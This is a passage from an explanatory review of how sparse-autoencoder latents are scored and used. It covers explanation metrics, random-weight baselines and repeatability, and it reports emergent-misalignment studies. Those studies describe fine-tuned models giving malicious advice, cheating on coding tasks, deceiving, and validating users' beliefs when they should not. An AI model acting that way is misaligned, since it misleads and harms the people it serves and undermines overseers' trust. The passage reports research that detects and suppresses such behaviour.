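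The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become rarer and more specific. A loose description covers even more text where the latent is inactive, and a few random excerpts are no more likely to include any of it. Measuring precision means finding many places where the explanation predicts an activation and checking whether the latent is active at each one. With the invented counts, finding 30 such places for the single unit "stop" would mean simulating activations on about 300,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues considered this far too expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator.

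Precision alone would favor explanations that are too narrow, just as recall alone favors ones that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that activates only on images of pets, tested on two dogs, a cat and three other animals. "Animal" gets perfect recall, "dog" and "cat" get perfect precision, and only "pet" gets both.

### Token patterns instead of English

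Gao and colleagues wanted to measure both precision and recall with little compute, so instead of English explanations they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a 2023 method that describes a unit by a collection of short token patterns.

N2G takes a passage that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the tokens in that ending with padding, one at a time. If the latent still activates, that position becomes a wildcard. Finally, it adds padding at the front to check whether the latent depends on the pattern's position in the text. For the unit in the example, "please don't stop" would probably shrink to "don't stop", and "don't ever stop" might become "don't [any token] stop".

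The researchers build the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measure recall on another 16. To measure precision, they find places where the patterns match and check whether the latent is active there. In one of their examples, a latent that activates on text about pranks and puns, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, which activates in strings of digits and codes, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05.

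N2G can only describe simple patterns, so a poor result may mean that the latent responds to a jumble of things, or that it responds to a clear idea that people express in many different words. The method is more useful for comparing autoencoders of the same size. With similar numbers of active latents, N2G's recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK autoencoders as for ReLU ones, and its precision was more than 0.9 times as high. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK removes many weak, spurious activations, which no short pattern would have predicted.

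The paper's main measure of explainability relied on token patterns. Explanation scores from a language model appear only in an appendix figure, which covers 400 random latents from each of several GPT-2 small autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found it "hard to read off trends" from these scores. Their impression was that most GPT-2 small latents made sense even on randomly chosen activations. They were less satisfied with the GPT-4 latents, because a large fraction of the random activations they looked at were still not monosemantic enough.

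### Predictions, known concepts and ablations

Gao and colleagues also measured how well the subject model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its residual stream. This is usually scored from 0%, for a residual stream set to zero, to 100%, for the original activations. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2% on GPT-4. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale, because setting the residual stream to zero makes the model's predictions so much worse. If, to use invented numbers again, the normal loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, a score of 98.2% still leaves the loss 0.18 above normal, which is a lot for a language model.

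"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposed a more natural scale, the pretraining compute needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as the original model does when running on the reconstruction. For GPT-4, this was 10% of its pretraining compute. This figure gives a much better idea of how much the reconstruction loses than the earlier figure for the same autoencoder.

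A second measure tested whether the latents included concepts that the researchers expected to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they tried to predict the label $y$ from one latent at a time and kept the best result:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before TopK, $w$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the result improved throughout training, even though the autoencoder was not trained on the labels. The measure takes little compute, but it is noisy and depends on people guessing correctly which concepts a model ought to have.

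The third measure concerned effects, which the 2023 explanations had left out. The researchers removed one active latent at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They then computed

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $T=16$, $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If $m$ of the changes are equal and the rest are zero, the squared ratio is exactly $m$, so the formula gives the effective share of token scores that the latent affects. For latents this was 10–14%, compared with 60% for coordinates of the residual stream and about 64% for random vectors. That is a clear improvement, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a typical latent still affected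 the equivalent of at least 5,000 of them at each position.

### Running GPT-2 on its explanations

The most demanding test measured how well the model predicted text when its activations were simulated from explanations. In 2023, the ablation score had replaced one neuron's activations with simulated ones. Gao and colleagues did this for every latent at once. N2G's patterns supplied the simulated activations, the decoder turned them into a residual stream, and GPT-2 small computed its predictions from that. The test penalises both missed and false activations in proportion to how much they worsen the predictions.

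In the best case, GPT-2 small predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. According to the 2025 version of the paper, N2G left most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed unexplained. Because N2G is so limited, the result is closer to a lower bound on how explainable the latents are than to a final measure of it. Still, no other test in the paper measures how well GPT-2 would work with only the parts the researchers could explain.

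Autoencoders with more latents in total did better on nearly all of these measures, but results were mixed for $k$, the number of latents active at each token. Raising $k$ made latents harder to describe with token patterns, but it improved the probe results up to a point and made the effects of ablation sparser. Both of those trends had reversed by $k=512$, where the scaling law had also stopped holding. Results also varied by layer, with better token patterns for latents in early layers and better probe and ablation results for those in later layers. The measures therefore did not show which $k$ was best. Choosing it by N2G alone would be risky because N2G results were better at small $k$, and in the toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*, too small a $k$ made every latent mix several features.

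### Detection and fuzzing

English explanations soon became much cheaper to score. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released tools that treat an explanation as a classifier and score it by how accurately it can be used to predict whether the latent is active in a given passage.

In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a few passages and picks out the ones that should activate the latent. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages for each latent, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 20 random passages. In fuzzing, every passage contains marked tokens, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Both tasks need only a yes or no for each passage, while simulation needs a number for each token, so smaller models can do them.

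EleutherAI put the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, used more passages and gave higher prices. Scoring 100,000 latents with Claude cost $5,500 by detection and $219,100 by simulating one token at a time. At those rates, scoring 16 million latents would cost about $880,000 by detection or $35 million by simulation. OpenAI's faster version of simulation costs much less, but it cannot use closed models that don't provide token probabilities.

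Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and seem to agree with human ratings about as well. When people rated 81 explanations, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Paulo and colleagues also found that latents scored significantly higher than neurons, even when they made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones at each token. This supports OpenAI's main reason for switching from neurons to latents.

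The "don't stop" problem remained. EleutherAI noted that random passages are a weak test of precision, since they rarely resemble the text that activates the latent. When the researchers asked a language model to write ten sentences that fit an explanation, for a significant fraction of explanations none of the sentences activated the latent. In fuzzing, the scoring model mostly failed to detect when the wrong tokens were marked.

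Some latents may also score badly because their explanations describe the text that activates them rather than their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. They proposed intervention scoring, which strengthens a latent and measures how well its explanation fits the text the model then writes. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones. An autoencoder can therefore contain useful latents that the 2023 method would count as failures.

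### High scores from untrained models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that latents can also score well for reasons unrelated to what the subject model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector for each token, even when a token repeated.

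In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random scores differed more in small models, which fits Anthropic's earlier test on a one-layer model.

The likely reason is that random weights still preserve a lot of information about which word went in. An autoencoder can then learn latents for single tokens, which are the easiest kind to explain. Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how many different tokens each latent responds to. In the trained model, but not in the random ones, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in each successive layer, as one would expect if they became more abstract. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

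Other researchers broadly accepted the result. According to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who both work on sparse autoencoders, considered it valid but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of it. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark whose first author is Karvonen, includes a version of the test on Pythia-1B. The trained model was only slightly ahead on explanation scores but far ahead on probes like OpenAI's. By this test, OpenAI's probe measure was more informative than the explanation score.

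Probes did worse on a different check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the subject model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In their most successful baseline, the decoder's directions had to stay close to random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This autoencoder nearly matched a normal one on detection-style explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on probes (0.69 against 0.72), and did as well at changing a fact in the model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). They point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. OpenAI's measure keeps the best latent for each task, so chance matches can raise its scores too.

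But that baseline is only partly random. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, a direction that stays within the limit can still have a component of 0.6 whose direction is set by training, and the encoder was trained as usual. When the researchers froze the encoder, so that chance largely determined what activated each latent, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. So the explanation score does fall when the latents are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders in general.

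Another possible check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and see which latents recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents from a GPT-2 with random weights can get high detection scores even though they do not recur from one training run to the next. Recurrence could therefore help identify latents that reflect something the model has learned.

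### How repeatable the scores are

Researchers also use explanation scores to compare autoencoder designs. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents Google DeepMind's public autoencoders, reports little difference in human ratings or simulation scores between TopK, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, the last of which keep every activation above a learned threshold. TopK's advantage over ReLU on token patterns does not seem to extend to the newer Gated and JumpReLU designs.

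Differences this small may be impossible to measure reliably. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the explanations, or the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices affected scores more than the autoencoder's design. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

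Average scores were fairly stable, but scores for individual latents were not. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated what share of the variation came from lasting differences between latents, where 1 means perfectly repeatable scores. When only the sample of passages changed, the share was about zero for simulation and below 0.2 for detection. The ten best latents in one sample were often no more likely than chance to be among the ten best in the next. Detection was the most stable method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the researchers only reworded the explanation, with shares of 0.24 and 0.27 on the two models they tested, compared with more than 0.8 for simulation and detection.

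This is a problem for fuzzing, the score that had agreed best with human ratings and that Heap and colleagues mainly used. The problem matters less for their conclusion, which is based on averages, than for anyone who uses a score to choose individual latents to study.

### Back to neurons

Some researchers still write explanations for neurons and score them by the correlation between simulated and real activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats neurons as polysemantic and gives each one several explanations. GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions from the texts that most activate a neuron and splits them into single conditions. A clustering step then groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o revises one explanation per group up to five times, using the scores as feedback.

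The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, to 0.39–0.52 in Llama and 0.55–0.66 in Gemma. These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's from 2023, because Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer and fitted each explanation to only part of the text that activated the neuron.

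Their count of meanings may also be too high. For one Llama neuron, the three explanations were the token "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), the names of towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These look more like one meaning described at three levels of breadth than three unrelated meanings. "Stop" had posed the same difficulty in 2023.

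## Whether the latents proved useful, June 2024 to July 2026

In June 2024, OpenAI hoped that latents would soon help researchers monitor and steer language models, and planned to test this on its frontier models. It acknowledged that after finding features at one point in a model, researchers would still have to work out how the model computes them and what later layers do with them.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Gao and colleagues, one of its authors estimated that it would probably take "a year or two" to deal with two main obstacles. Autoencoders might not efficiently capture every kind of information, such as circular features, and autoencoders trained on the residual stream were not quite the right tool for finding circuits, the connected parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. The author thought scaling up to cover everything a model does might take another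 year, but called both numbers "basically made up". The author did not expect to find anything dangerous inside GPT-4 and thought most of the value would come from learning how such models work.

### Tracing bad behaviour to a latent

A year later, OpenAI used an autoencoder to investigate a problem in GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning the model (training it further) on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion. Among them, Dupré la Tour had co-written the 2024 paper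 and Dan Mossing had worked on the 2023 neuron project.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They used text from the model's original training because they expected the relevant features to have formed then. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose.

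The researchers then tested the top 1,000 latents by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations at every token, or subtracting it for the opposite effect. A grader model counted the misaligned answers. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each latent so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that most strongly made the original GPT-4o misaligned and could also make the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

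They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" latent. It activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

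The change in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, which is partly to be expected because the researchers had selected the latent for rising in many of the same models. Two other results are more informative. The latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although misalignment did not appear on the test questions until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

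OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the plain-language announcement, suggests that such methods could become an "early warning system" during training, but calls steering a "blunt instrument". Subtracting the latent's direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The best remedy in the study was to fine-tune the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which realigned it without using an autoencoder.

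Wang and colleagues said they had made progress faster with the autoencoder than with simpler methods, and the project made them more optimistic about autoencoders. They acknowledged that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the bad behaviour, a language model could easily grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the harmful changes were likely to stand out. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But the steering test required them to know which behaviour to look for.

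### Helpful latents and attribution

The June study had looked at latents that became more active after bad training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell the most. Many of those that could realign the model related to answering questions or giving advice. The latent with the largest drop activates most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's message and on instructional web pages. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while every other realigning latent made the answers less coherent.

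Suppressing many of these helpful latents in the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned. The toxic persona latent could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, so the two kinds of latent seem to play different roles.

Comparing activations has two weaknesses. A latent may change a lot without causing the behaviour, and the method needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. To address both problems, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated each latent's effect on particular answers from a single model. If $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation vector, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer, the attribution is

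$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

This approximates how much the loss would rise, making the answer less likely, if the activation along $d_i$ were set to its average. If the activation is 3 above average in that direction and the gradient along it is −0.2, the attribution is 0.6. Measuring the effect directly would take a separate run of the model for each of 2 million latents, whereas one gradient gives an estimate for all of them. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes much between the actual and average values. It also ignores the encoder, so the method uses the autoencoder only as a list of directions to check.

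For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the attribution for a good answer from the attribution for a bad one, then averaged the differences. They did this with 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the top 100 latents could steer the behaviour when the researchers ranked latents by attribution difference than when they ranked them by activation difference.

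The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the text that most activates this latent as long political argument, and the answers produced by steering with it as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". An explanation based only on the activating text, like those from 2023, would have missed much of what the latent does.

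Language models helped write the interpretations in all three studies, a practice that came directly from the neuron project. OpenAI used o3 in June and GPT-5 in December, and people also inspected the latents in the two persona studies. But the researchers now judged a latent's importance mainly by steering with it, not by an explanation score.

### Comparisons with simple probes

Monitoring often means detecting something specific, such as a user's intent to cause harm. A standard tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of linear probes and autoencoder latents on this task. They had expected that a probe using only a few latents would pick up the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and would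 therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts came from different sources and used different tricks to disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look harmful. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the test prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test prompts. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

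Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison across 113 classification datasets. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of five ordinary probing methods would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its accuracy on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, autoencoder probes did no better with mislabelled data and worse when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate on the French translation.

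Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on a single dataset, using each latent's highest activation in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that with this technique, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information across tokens.

These tests assume that a classifier built from a few understandable concepts should generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues also became less sure that an ideal autoencoder would do better. One DeepMind result doesn't depend on that assumption. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the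 autoencoder had lost some information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because other groups had also reported negative results. They still considered autoencoders useful for some purposes, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability.

### Looking for unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, and that autoencoders should be more useful for discovering concepts they don't yet know, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or a new predictor of a health outcome. OpenAI's persona study partly fits this description, because the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour but found the characters associated with it using the autoencoder.

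In one probing study, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent responding to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Only their harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They fixed the data before running the comparison, and the fix also helped the linear probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its output often differed from the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote among three language models marked 25% of the labels as wrong. An ordinary classifier had also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, so the discovery did not require the autoencoder. But the latent was considerably more accurate than the classifier on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because its training had not used the wrong labels.

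Researchers can also find unexpected patterns with a linear probe by looking at the text that activates it most. But the probe combines everything that distinguishes the two classes into a single direction, while an autoencoder can separate several patterns for researchers to consider one by one. This advantage is harder to measure than accuracy on a classification task.

### Whether better reconstruction helps

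Improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, as OpenAI had done in 2024, might not be enough to make their latents more useful. *SAEBench* compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures and found that better reconstruction often didn't bring better results on other tasks. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to learn broad and narrow concepts together. Yet the Matryoshka autoencoders did better on most of the tests of whether latents detect concepts and keep them separate.

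One of these tests measures absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by letting its "pig" latent also stand for "mammal" and switching the "mammal" latent off. Similarly, a latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. This makes the activations sparser without hurting reconstruction, but anyone using the latent as a detector would miss the words it skips.

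As autoencoders grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, reconstruction and explanation scores generally improved, but absorption got worse. Most designs also became less effective at removing an unwanted association, such as a classifier's reliance on gender when it predicts someone's profession. Gao and colleagues had found that larger autoencoders did better on nearly all their measures, but those measures did not include tests of this kind. The comparison between sizes may be somewhat unfair to the larger autoencoders, because all sizes were trained on the same amount of data, while OpenAI trained each autoencoder in its main series until it stopped improving.

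*SynthSAEBench* finds the same mismatch in artificial data whose true features are known. One type of autoencoder, which picks its latents in sequence, reconstructed the data better by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. The researchers built the data to fit the autoencoder's assumptions, so features that violate those assumptions can't explain its errors.

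### Training a model with fewer connections

By November 2025, Gao was working on a different approach. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new language models in which most of the weights, the learned numbers that connect one unit to another, are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. This method mainly restricts the connections, unlike Anthropic's abandoned attempt to make neurons monosemantic by forcing their activations to be sparse.

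Notes by someone who attended Gao's talk on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* give some reasons for the change. An autoencoder can show which features are present in a layer, but not how the model uses them to compute the next layer's features, which was the circuit obstacle in the 2024 forecast. Transcoders, which use sparse latents to imitate what a layer computes, are meant to address this. But their errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the connections between latents in different layers are still dense. Allowing more latents to be active at once eventually removes the bottleneck that makes them useful, while adding more latents in total splits features into pieces that no longer make sense.

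According to the same notes, Gao also criticised the TopK paper for not properly checking what its latents represent, which means a label could still be too broad, as "stop" was in 2023. Gao prefers to test a latent by replacing its activations with hand-made labels for whether the concept has appeared in the text, then seeing if the model still works. This resembles the 2023 ablation score, except that a person provides the replacement values instead of the simulator.

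To test the sparse models, the researchers wrote simple tasks and cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still perform each one. In one task, a model trained on Python code has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit detects the opening quotation mark, classifies it as single or double, and copies that information to the end of the string. It uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons, and two channels of an attention head. When the researchers remove the circuit's few connections from the full model, the model fails at the task.

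Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. But the sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and the team thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever train a frontier model this way. They had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in these small models, large parts of the computation remain unexplained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the longer-term aim as a fully understandable model about as capable as GPT-3. The researchers also have preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, using learned maps between their activations.

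*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the ordinary models it examined. A weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

Circular features, the other obstacle in the 2024 forecast, were also still a problem two years later. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes several ways latents can represent a curved structure. Each latent captures only part of it, so researchers have to work out which latents belong together.

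### Autoencoders in use in 2026

Anthropic was still using autoencoders on its own models in 2026. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Its researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model does something worrying, then look for important latents that were active. These may indicate more general tendencies, such as distress or an awareness of being tested. The researchers can use the latents to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the model produced the behaviour.

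Anthropic found this process "unwieldy" because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. Many concern grammar or particular words and have no bearing on safety. For its report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company narrowed the search by comparing the latents active on contrasting prompts.

It was also trying an autoencoder that averages the residual stream over a whole message, giving one short list of latents per message instead of one per token. In a test on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the assistant wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active latents in an ordinary autoencoder concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the top latent in the new one responded to wrong answers in number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sets of latents as descriptions of a message, it chose the new ones 77% of the time.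 When Sonnet used the latents to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new ones and 95% with the ordinary ones.
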